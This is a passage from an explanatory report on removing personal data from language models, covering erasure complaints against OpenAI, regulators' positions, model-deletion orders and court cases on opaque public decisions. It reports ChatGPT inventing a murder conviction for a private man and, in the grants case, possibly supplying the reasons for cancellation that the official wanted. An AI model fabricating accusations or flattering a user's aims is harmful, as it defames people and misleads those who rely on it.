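The model's poor results on trivia are unsurprising, since many facts appear in only a few texts. But a model trained this way can also make false claims about what it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on new Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products. When the model wrote about those products, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The noise flattens the model's predictions, which makes wrong words more likely. A housing office that used such a model might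 therefore protect the people in the training data but make more false statements about the people in its files.

### Why protecting a text does not protect a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If k sequences mention Marta, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 2 and two sequences, the factor is about 55, so a probability of 1 per cent could rise to 55 per cent. With three sequences it is about 403, and the guarantee no longer prevents a probability of 1 per cent from rising to 100 per cent. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

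A story published once could still appear in several sequences. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. A long article may also span more than one sequence.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples from its training data and found no memorised passages. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 10.7 per cent for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9 per cent for a larger Gemma model, both trained without differential privacy. In 200 further attempts to obtain contact details,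 two outputs contained details of real people, although the researchers couldn't confirm that these came from the training data. These results don't violate the differential privacy guarantee, which was not meant to cover repeated text.

A per-person guarantee would treat all of Marta's texts as one record. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where it is clear which data belongs to which user. A housing office can tell from its case numbers, but nobody can tell for the web, where one article may concern ten people and name only some of them.

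Even a per-person guarantee does not delete a person's data. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that deletion requires a record to have no influence, which would mean ε = 0, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from anyone. With any higher ε, the guarantee still allows Marta's story a small influence on the model, and her deletion request doesn't change that.

To show that the model is anonymous, the developer would still have to test what it reveals about her. The European Data Protection Board counts differential privacy as evidence of anonymity, but a limit of 7.4 times per sequence doesn't by itself make the probability of extraction insignificant, and it guarantees little for a story with several copies.

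### Keeping records outside the weights

The simplest way to avoid having to remove personal data from a model is not to train on it. Google filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's training data, as it had for an earlier model. A program can recognise email addresses and phone numbers by their format, but it can't find a story about an eviction that way. Deleting every name would also remove what a useful model should learn about ministers and authors, and Marta's street and the date might still identify her. Even a filter that caught 99 per cent of reports about private people would leave 100,000 in a web collection that contained 10 million.

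An office can go further and never train on its own records. It keeps them in a database from which software supplies passages to the model, an arrangement known as retrieval. The software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an official asks about Marta's household, the software converts the question into an embedding too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. The model uses the prompt to answer, and its weights don't change.

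Deletion is then ordinary database work. The office removes Marta's documents, the passages cut from them and the embeddings, which it should treat as copies because the software computed them from her text. The next answer can't draw on any of these. An official can confirm the deletion by searching the database, without a statistical test or access to the model's weights. The office can also help explain an answer by applying context attribution to the passages the model received.

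### Copies that remain

Deleting a record from the database does not delete copies the system has made elsewhere. The prompt with Marta's payslips and the model's two paragraphs may be in the office's log, and perhaps in the supplier's. A cache may also hold results stored to avoid repeating a calculation. Restoring a backup brings deleted records back, so the office needs a list of deletions to reapply afterwards. That list should use case codes rather than names. X similarly warns that identifiers in the log that replay depends on may reveal who the deleted people were. He also stresses that his tests show only that a text is absent from the data used for replay. Backups, caches and saved states of the model may still contain it.

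Fine-tuning on files stores information from them in the model's weights. If the supplier trains its next version on customers' logs, or the office fine-tunes a model on past decisions, deleting Marta's file no longer deletes everything the system learned from it. Copies that other people hold also remain when the original is changed or withdrawn. A customer who fine-tuned a model in March still has the March weights after the developer retrains the original without the story, and anyone who downloaded a FlexOlmo module still has it after its owner withdraws it.

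The two legal requirements conflict here because a counterfactual test on Marta's file depends on records that a thorough deletion would remove. A sensible rule would be to keep those records with her case file until she can no longer challenge the decision, then delete the records and the file together.

### What a public body could use today

Retrieval is the obvious choice for the housing office. It works with almost any model the city can license or run, and it lets the office delete case files it no longer needs. The contract should forbid the supplier to train on the city's data and set a date by which the supplier must delete its logs.

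If the city fine-tunes a model on its 5,000 past decisions, it should choose one it can run itself. It can then meet a deletion request by fine-tuning the original model again on the remaining decisions. X's run on a model of 2.8 billion weights took less than an hour on one processor. At that scale the city hardly needs shards or a replay log, which would mainly be useful for much larger training runs, where they are still unproven.

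The city could also fine-tune a model with differential privacy, using open software such as the library in Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, and could apply the protection per applicant. But 5,000 decisions may be too few to train on with the noise this method adds. Ramesh and colleagues added 20,000 unrelated articles to their few hundred for this reason. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't protect anything the original model has already memorised. VaultGemma avoids this problem, and Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page describes it as adaptable for sensitive work. After some fine-tuning it might be able to sort incoming letters, but its low scores make it a poor choice for assessing benefit applications.

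FlexOlmo is less practical for a single city. If each of the 5,000 decisions has 1,000 tokens, the city has 5 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what each module in the experiments was trained on. A group of national agencies could come closer to that amount. The Allen Institute's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) does name government as a possible user, and it invites organisations with sensitive data to work with the institute.

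These options satisfy different requests:

| What the person asks | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "Delete my case file" | Retrieval, if the office also clears the logs and other copies |
| "Delete my file from the model you trained" | Retraining the city's own small model without it |
| "Withdraw our whole collection" (from an organisation) | Removing its FlexOlmo module |
| "Don't let the model reveal what you hold on me" | Differential privacy per person, within its stated limit |
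| "Delete the newspaper story about me from the model you license" | Nothing the city can do to the model itself |

The city could switch to another model, but that one may have learned from the same web pages. For the eviction story, Marta has to turn to the company that trained the model.

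## Erasure requests to chatbot companies

Two people in Europe have tried to make OpenAI correct or delete what ChatGPT writes about them. The privacy group noyb took both cases to data protection authorities.

### A wrong date of birth

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). Noyb's founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to tell him what data it held on him and where that data came from.

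OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him. He had also asked what data OpenAI had processed and where it came from, but OpenAI disclosed nothing about either. In April 2024 noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate, to order OpenAI to answer these questions and comply with the GDPR, and to fine the company.

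OpenAI's first answer is credible, because a model has no field for a date of birth that an engineer could overwrite. If the wrong date came from a web page, OpenAI could leave that page out of the next training run. But the date may instead be a guess, because some date is always the most probable continuation of "was born on", even if the training data contained no date of birth for Schrems. In that case there would be no text to delete, and OpenAI would do better to train the model to respond that it doesn't have the date.

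The failure to answer the question about sources is harder to excuse, because a company can keep records of its training data and search them for a name regardless of how the model works.

### An invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint by noyb (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but ChatGPT got his home town and number of sons right. He told noyb he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it.

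The Decoder notes that it is unclear where the correct details came from. They may have been in the training data, or some may have been correct by chance. A plausible explanation for the murder claim is that texts explaining who a private person is are often news reports, and news reports about private people are often about crimes.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order the company to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation and consider a fine. The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, under which an organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. OpenAI told reporters it was still reviewing the case.

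By then ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, because OpenAI had set it up to search the web when asked about people. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that the false story may still be in the system, since OpenAI uses conversations for training by default. On this view, Holmen could be certain the story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the whole model.

That goes further than the complaint, which asks only for fine-tuning, and the smaller request suits the harm better. If the model made up the story as it wrote, the only stored copy may be the conversation, which OpenAI can delete. Retraining would not stop a new model from inventing a different crime. A regulator could instead turn off web search, ask the model about Holmen 1,000 times and count the accusations. If there were none, the true rate for that wording of the question would probably be below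 about 0.3 per cent.

OpenAI could also dispute whether an invented story is Holmen's personal data. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that standard Holmen has a strong case, because ChatGPT presented the murders as news, with a date, a place and a prison sentence.

### How blocking a name works

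The simplest filter checks the model's output against a list of names as the model writes, and stops the answer when it finds a match. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Such a filter affects everyone with the same name. If 30 other people share Marta's full name, ChatGPT can no longer help any of them with a CV or letter that contains it. If the housing office's supplier uses the same filter, the model will also stop partway through assessing Marta's own benefit application, and she will be worse off for having exercised her rights.

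A narrower filter could block only answers that contain both her name and the word "eviction". This would spare most of her namesakes, but it would miss an answer saying she had "lost her flat over unpaid rent". The company could have a second model check every answer for statements about her eviction, however they are worded. This would catch more paraphrases, but it would add to the cost of every answer, and the second model would still make mistakes.

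A filter of this kind might also have helped Schrems by removing statements about his date of birth and leaving the rest. OpenAI told him it could block either everything about him or nothing, but that was a limit of the tool it offered him in 2024, and regulators shouldn't treat it as a permanent limit of the technology. Blocking everything would also have been bad for the public, since people have good reasons to ask about someone who campaigns on European law.

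OpenAI also has a form for requesting the removal of personal data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, the form will probably limit the damage but not solve the problem.

### Where the cases stand

Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. noyb had tried to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly does sales and that the company makes the relevant decisions in the United States.

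The complaint about Schrems reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025. Ireland has led on Holmen's complaint since June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after it was filed.

Other enforcement has achieved little more. Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT's data processing in March 2023 and fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe: One Fine, Zero Survivors* (2026).

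Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to influence products before they launch. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In those years it dealt with companies, including OpenAI, about some 180 AI products and services. The Commission credits this work with significant improvements in areas such as transparency and the protection of children. Most engagements ended in recommendations. Schrems and Holmen can learn little from the report, because it has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure, and this kind of supervision is separate from complaint handling.

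### Whether the law can require retraining

According to the European Data Protection Board's expert report on erasure requests (EDPB, 2025), full retraining effectively implements the rights to correction and erasure and works well for small models. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a person can insist on it for a large model despite the cost.

Juliussen and others argue that a person can request full retraining to have her data erased. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) quotes their reasoning that full retraining is the only current method with a proven guarantee, so a request for it has a legal basis in Article 17. This slightly overstates the technical point, because a company that prepared for deletion before training can sometimes prove deletion with less work. But the premise is true for an ordinary finished model.

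The wording of the GDPR gives this view some support. The regulation mentions cost or disproportionate effort where it requires a company to tell *others* about an erasure, but the duty to erase has no such exception. A lawyer for Marta could argue that lawmakers knew how to allow for cost and chose not to here.

The French authority, CNIL, takes a different view. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), it accepts that people have rights over a model that contains their data, but allows a company to weigh a request against its freedom to conduct a business. The sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do count in the person's favor, while the company can cite the computing power, staff and money that compliance would take, and its environmental impact. In CNIL's example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model.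 CNIL concludes, in a passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, that the company may in principle reject the request because retraining is so expensive.

CNIL considers filters imperfect, but it also considers retraining expensive and delicate. Grasshoff and colleagues read its guidance as treating filters as an emergency measure for when every other option would be disproportionate. On that reading, a company would have to explain why it can't do more before relying on a filter.

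Under CNIL's approach, the three people in this section would fare differently. Schrems is a public figure complaining about a wrong date of birth, so retraining a model for him would be hard to justify. Holmen has a much stronger claim, because CNIL mentions false accusations of criminal conduct as a harm that can justify an objection. Marta's story is true but painful, and she never sought publicity. She could probably expect a filter, but not a new model made for her alone.

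The cost also depends on how a company groups its requests. If retraining costs 100 million euros, doing it for 10,000 people at once costs 10,000 euros each. If the company is about to train a new model anyway, the only added cost of leaving out Marta's story is finding it. A reasonable order might therefore require the company to apply a filter immediately and remove the material from the next model's training data. CNIL allows for something similar, since it expects companies to tell people when a change to the training data will not reach the existing model immediately.

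A developer that has deleted its training data can't retrain its model, as the EDPB report points out. Yet CNIL doesn't require developers to keep training data just to answer erasure requests when they can't identify the people in it. There is a good privacy reason for this, since keeping the data means keeping everyone else's details too. But it also lets a developer rule out retraining, the most thorough remedy, by deleting the data.

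### Saying that the person cannot be found

Before any argument about cost, a developer may reply that it can't find Marta in its model. Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require organisations to collect extra information just to identify someone, and CNIL thinks developers will often be unable to identify people in their models at present. It recommends that the developer invite her to send more information, such as prompts that bring up the story, and use it to query the model.

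Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of Article 11 could become a dangerous loophole. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also says that organisations must not use Article 11 to avoid their duties. Marta can make it harder for the company to rely on Article 11 by sending a link to the article, its date and a few questions that lead the model to produce the story. But she would need to know what the model can output, and she could easily choose the wrong questions.

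In 2024 the ICO asked companies and the public how generative AI could respect these rights, and received 28 responses. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that developers and industry groups mostly called retraining impractical or technically unfeasible and preferred filters on the finished product. One large developer wanted the organisations that use its models to be mainly responsible. The housing office would then be mainly responsible for erasing a story from the model, even though it cannot change the model's weights.

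Civil society groups replied that if developers can't uphold people's rights, developing and using their models is unlawful, and the developers must retrain the models on compliant data. The groups also doubted that filters work.

The ICO accepts parts of both positions. It says that filters may not be enough because they leave the data in the model, and that processing may be unlawful if a company has no effective way to meet requests. But it also says the right to erasure has limits. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't need consent, may keep processing the data if those interests override the person's. According to the ICO, this exemption doesn't apply to the right to correct inaccurate data. Holmen and Schrems therefore have a firmer basis for their requests than Marta, whose story is accurate.

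Developers did not give the regulator clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures that would work. This considerably weakens their case for filters, because they are the ones who could measure how often a filter fails.

### Avoid, remove, protect

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would settle part of the dispute, but only for sensitive data. Unless an exception applies, the GDPR prohibits processing such data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A developer who collects billions of web pages will inevitably collect some of it. The proposal adds an exception for AI if the developer tries to avoid collecting sensitive data, removes what it finds anyway and, where removal would take disproportionate effort, protects the data from disclosure.

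Suppose the eviction story mentions that Marta lost her job because of depression. The company must delete the article from its dataset because it can do so easily. If the model has memorised the detail, the company will probably argue that removal would take disproportionate effort, and a filter will then be enough. The rule would not cover the rent arrears in the same article, because debts are not sensitive data in this sense. It also would not cover Holmen's invented conviction, because the GDPR deals with criminal records in a separate article.

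The case for the rule is practical. Read strictly, the present ban could make a language model unlawful because of a few medical details its developer never wanted, and authorities have shown no desire to ban such models. A duty to protect the data without delay could help people sooner than an impossible duty to remove them. The rule also fits CNIL's call for "realistic and proportionate solutions".

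A standard based on effort could reward carelessness, because a developer's own choices largely determine how much effort removal takes. A developer that logs its training run or trains its model in separate modules can remove data more easily, so it will be required to do so more often. A careless competitor could claim that removal takes disproportionate effort and install a filter instead. Regulators could avoid this by asking how much effort removal would have taken a developer who had prepared for it.

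The rule also wouldn't exempt less sensitive data from the right to erasure, though companies may cite it to argue that the law can't demand more for data about rent arrears than for data about depression. The rule only sets conditions for an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. It doesn't change Article 17, so the right to erasure would continue to apply alongside it.

### What the member states changed

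The member states' position of October 2026 adds new safeguards here, so these conditions may still change. Public debate has mostly been about another article, now numbered 88bis, which covers personal data in general. noyb's *AI* reports that this article would let companies rely on legitimate interest whenever they process personal data "in the context of AI". They would not need consent, even for chats and posts that people wrote decades ago.

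Schrems calls this "digital expropriation" and says it mainly benefits the large American companies that already hold the most data. noyb also criticises the EU institutions for using a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. The member states' text refers to the right to object and the general duty to take protective measures, but noyb dismisses these safeguards because both already apply.

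The Commission presents its package as a simplification that keeps a high level of protection. That description has some merit, because a common rule would make it clearer to developers what they may do. Authorities already accept legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, but each company has to justify it case by case, and different authorities may judge the same practice differently. noyb's claim that companies could use the data with "virtually no restrictions" seems too strong, since people could still object.

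But the article could make erasure harder to get. Marta can demand erasure if a company processed her data unlawfully. If the law presumes that training is lawful, she largely loses that argument. She would have to object on grounds specific to her own situation, and the company could reply that it has compelling reasons to continue, such as the cost of retraining. The European Parliament could still insist on a stronger right to object.

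### Copies further down the supply chain

Even a company that grants Marta's request may control only one copy of the model. Developers pass models on to distributors, who adapt them and pass them on again. Grasshoff and colleagues call the later versions "models in the dark", because most of the people and companies involved know only those they deal with directly.

Suppose a developer publishes a model that has memorised the eviction story. Ten companies adapt it, ten others adapt each of those versions, and ten more adapt each of these, making 1,110 derived models. The developer may know the first ten companies and none of the others. If Marta complains to the developer, the derived models stay as they are. If she complains to a company at the end of the chain, it may fix its own version, but the other 1,109 and the original remain unchanged.

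The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends keeping logs of downloads and, for datasets, using licences that oblige users to pass on the effects of erasure requests. Developers could put the same clause in their model licences, but it would only work if each company in the chain followed it. A removal method that worked on the original model may also fail on an adapted one, so a company that receives the notice may need to find its own.

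A model is much easier to correct when the developer runs it on its own servers. Customers send their prompts to the developer, so when it replaces the model, the change reaches all of them at once. This gives the housing office a reason to prefer a hosted model, though running its own copy would give it more control over its files. If the office does run its own copy, the supplier should have to deliver corrected versions, and the office should have to install them by a fixed date.

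Marta also has to find out whether the story comes from the model itself. CNIL points out that a chatbot may instead take information from a web search or a connected database. If that happened here, nobody needs to retrain the model. She should ask the newspaper or the search engine to remove the page from search results, or ask whoever runs the database to delete its copy.

### Orders to destroy a model

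The most severe remedy is an order to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, issued such an order to Everalbum in 2021. The company had used some customers' photos from its storage app, Ever, to develop facial recognition technology. According to the FTC, it misled people about when the app applied facial recognition to their photos, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts despite promising to delete them.

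The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without people's express consent. It also had to delete every facial recognition model and algorithm it had developed with its users' photos or videos. Because the company had built these with data it had obtained or kept improperly, the FTC could stop it from benefiting from them without showing that the models had memorised anyone's face.

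The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, after the system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

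None of these cases involved a generative model, and no company appears to have received such an order for a large language model. In its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. The European Data Protection Board has confirmed that authorities in Europe can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully, but the order must be proportionate.

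Proportionality is the main obstacle to ordering a company to delete a chatbot's model. Everalbum's models served one company's business, whereas a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users who did nothing wrong. An authority would have to explain why a fine, a filter or a deadline for retraining was not enough. The American cases also depended on how a company had treated its own customers. Marta was never a customer of the company that copied her story from a newspaper's website, so it never made her a promise it could break.

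Still, deleting a model leaves no weights on the company's own servers that could contain a person's data, whereas an order to remove only that person's data can lead to disputes about whether the weights still contain them. Deletion would suit a small model that a company had built mainly from unlawfully obtained records. If the housing office's supplier had secretly trained a model on thousands of applicants' files, for example, an authority could order the supplier to delete the model without harming many other people.

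## Courts on public decisions that cannot be explained

Even if the model were destroyed, Marta would still have to ask a court to overturn the refusal of her housing benefit, and the court would have to review a decision that nobody can fully explain. Judges have dealt with related cases for about a decade. The earlier ones concern scoring systems that an authority or a company kept secret, while a ruling from May 2026 concerns officials who used ChatGPT.

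### A secret system for finding welfare fraud

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax administration and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run it on their combined records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including housing, debts, taxes, benefits and fines. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

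A foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced names and addresses with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud, more for rarer signs, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. The foundation then decoded the flagged records and sent them to a government inspectorate, where analysts chose the people worth investigating. The minister sent the bodies involved a "risk report" on each of these people, which could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

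Lawmakers had mentioned one possible sign of fraud, having several garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. Suppose the garages counted for three points, the vehicles for four, and the cut-off was six. A man with both would score seven. If he knew these numbers, he could reply that two of the garages belong to his sister. The whole model might fit on a few pages, but the state did not disclose the signs it used, the points, the cut-off or the data used in any particular project. It argued that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection.

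The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn by itself. It gave the judges no way to check this. They accepted that SyRI was not using self-learning methods at the time, but noted that the law allowed such methods.

The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a government to interfere with it only as far as necessary. They weighed the state's interest in fighting fraud against the harm to the people whose data it used. They agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud, which cost it hundreds of millions of euros. In assessing the harm, they considered the amount of data, the effect of a risk report on a person, and the system's secrecy.

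The secrecy made it hard for people to defend themselves against a risk report, because they could not know what had led to it. It also prevented anyone outside the government from checking for discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants. The analysts' check for errors did not reassure the judges, because their method was secret too. The court held that the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the provisions behind it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that had sued.

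The court did not ban secret models, and it left room for other safeguards that might compensate for the secrecy. It also refused to order the state to hand over the risk models. Its objections went beyond secrecy, because no independent body reviewed each project in advance to see whether it needed so much data.

### Two American scores

A Houston school district used scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. A private company calculated the scores from pupils' test results with secret software. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce them even with more access to the code than a teacher would get. Correcting one teacher's score would have required rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

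In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on the claim that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something such as a job. The parties settled before the trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores if nobody could verify them.

Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the company behind it treated the calculation as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could at least check the answers and public records used to calculate the score.

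The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, for instance that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies suggest the program may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. These warnings are accurate but not very useful, because a judge still doesn't know how far to discount the score.

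Both cases involved a trade secret, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the different results. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of her score. The Wisconsin court believed the sentencing judge had enough grounds for the sentence apart from the score.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the cancellations for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created that January. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and their testimony.

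The agency's staff had already rated the grants for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants in which the staff had found no such link. He began his prompt with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. According to Fortune (2026), he also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

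ChatGPT labeled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI because the project celebrated the culture of that period. It gave the same label to an edition of ancient Roman laws and to old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It labeled a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fortune reports that a history museum in North Carolina lost a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and cooling system.

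The human review was minimal. Fox and Cavanaugh read the descriptions in the spreadsheet but none of the applications. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had kept after examining ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it. The judge counted 1,057 grants that the government had cancelled because of the DEI label alone.

The law gave the agency's chairperson the power to decide on grants. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he objected that some of them showed no connection to DEI and that those projects should continue, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. DOGE staff then sent the notices from an outside email account, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf". The notices cited the agency's priorities and the president's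 agenda, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. She found that they violated the right to free speech by punishing grantees for their perceived viewpoints, and that they singled out projects by race, religion, sex and other characteristics. DOGE also had no legal power to cancel the grants. She ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not order immediate payment.

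The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Under this reasoning, any authority would find it hard to blame a model for its own decisions.

The ruling does not establish that relying on output nobody can explain makes a decision unlawful. The grantees originally also claimed that the government acted arbitrarily and without considering each grant individually. That claim comes closest to the question of whether it does, but the judge did not decide it.

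She treated ChatGPT's explanations as evidence of discrimination. Officials had adopted these explanations as their grounds, and Fox defended several of them under oath. He agreed, for example, that the documentary about the massacre was DEI because it focused on a single race. The explanations were therefore good evidence of the government's reasons, even if they misstated what influenced ChatGPT's answers, as models' explanations often do.

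### What disclosure can settle

The Dutch state could have ended the uncertainty about SyRI by publishing its risk model. An expert could then have recalculated a person's score and questioned each step. The Houston score was harder to reproduce, but its makers had also designed the statistical formula behind it and could describe it. A court can respond to this kind of secrecy by ordering disclosure, perhaps only to a judge or an expert, as the EU's highest court accepted for trade secrets in credit scoring.

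The government was also secretive at first in the grants case. It gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none showed how the grants were selected. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. This disclosure strongly influenced the outcome, because the question officials put to ChatGPT showed what they were looking for.

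No court order could have produced the rest, because even if OpenAI had handed over ChatGPT's weights, nobody could have read in them why a Dutch colonial house received a "yes". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. That is plausible, since the words "relate at all" make a yes more likely, but the documents can't confirm it.

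A counterfactual test could provide some evidence. An expert could give the same version of ChatGPT the same descriptions, but ask whether each project is *mainly* about DEI, or add that the user hopes to keep the grants. If the share of yes answers fell from 90 to 20 per cent (invented figures), the original wording would explain most of them. The test still wouldn't show how ChatGPT reached any one answer.

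Marta's case would be harder than the grantees'. Her lawyer could obtain the housing office's instructions to the model, her file, the model's output and the official's notes. If the office had instructed the model to look for foreign surnames, she would win easily. But it would more likely have instructed the model to apply the income limit fairly, and the output would cite her payslips. Everything the office could disclose would look proper, even if her surname had made a refusal more likely.

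It is uncertain how the Hague court's reasoning would apply to a model of this kind. The judges quoted a warning from the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system finds a connection. The Council concluded that an authority that relies even partly on such a system "is unable to properly justify its actions". Taken literally, this would rule out language models for almost any official decision. It does not allow for the possibility that an official has sufficient grounds of her own.

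A court could also weigh the interests less favourably for an authority that uses an opaque language model. The Dutch state had a reason for its secrecy, since fraudsters might have adapted to a published model. A language model's opacity does not protect an investigation, so the authority would have to argue that the model's usefulness justifies it. A judge who was not convinced could not remove the opacity by ordering disclosure.

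It counts in the authority's favour that it would not be hiding anything, and the Hague court was open to safeguards that compensate for a lack of insight. An independent auditor could test the model for discrimination before the authority used it and publish the results. This would address much of the court's concern about bias, but it would do less to help a person defend herself, because Marta can't learn what happened with her file from a low rate of bias across 10,000 files.

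### Whether an official's own reasons are enough

If an official at the housing office adds up the payslips herself and finds Marta's household over the limit, she has to refuse, and a court can repeat her calculation. An official's own reasons cure the defect in such a case because the rules and facts leave her hardly any choice.

An official's stated reasons make up less well for an unexplained score when the official has discretion. Most criminal records contain something that supports a longer sentence and something that supports a shorter one. A judge who has just read that a defendant is "high risk" may give more weight to what supports a longer sentence and sincerely believe that the score made no difference. In the Loomis case, the sentencing judge stated that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody could test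 his claim, because a judge can't decide the same case again without having seen the score.

An authority could avoid the problem by having officials write down a provisional decision before they see the model's output. Comparing it with their final decision would show how often the output changed their minds. But this would use up much of the time the model was meant to save, so the authority might do it only for a random sample of cases.

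An official's own reasons also don't make a decision lawful if its ground is unlawful. If McDonald had read every application and agreed that the projects concerned DEI, the cancellations would still have punished grantees for their viewpoints. McMahon left the agency free to act against individual grantees on lawful grounds, such as a breach of the grant's terms.

They also help little when a model only selects people for investigation. Investigators needed evidence beyond a SyRI report before they could punish anyone, but the Hague court held that the report itself had a significant effect on the person it concerned.

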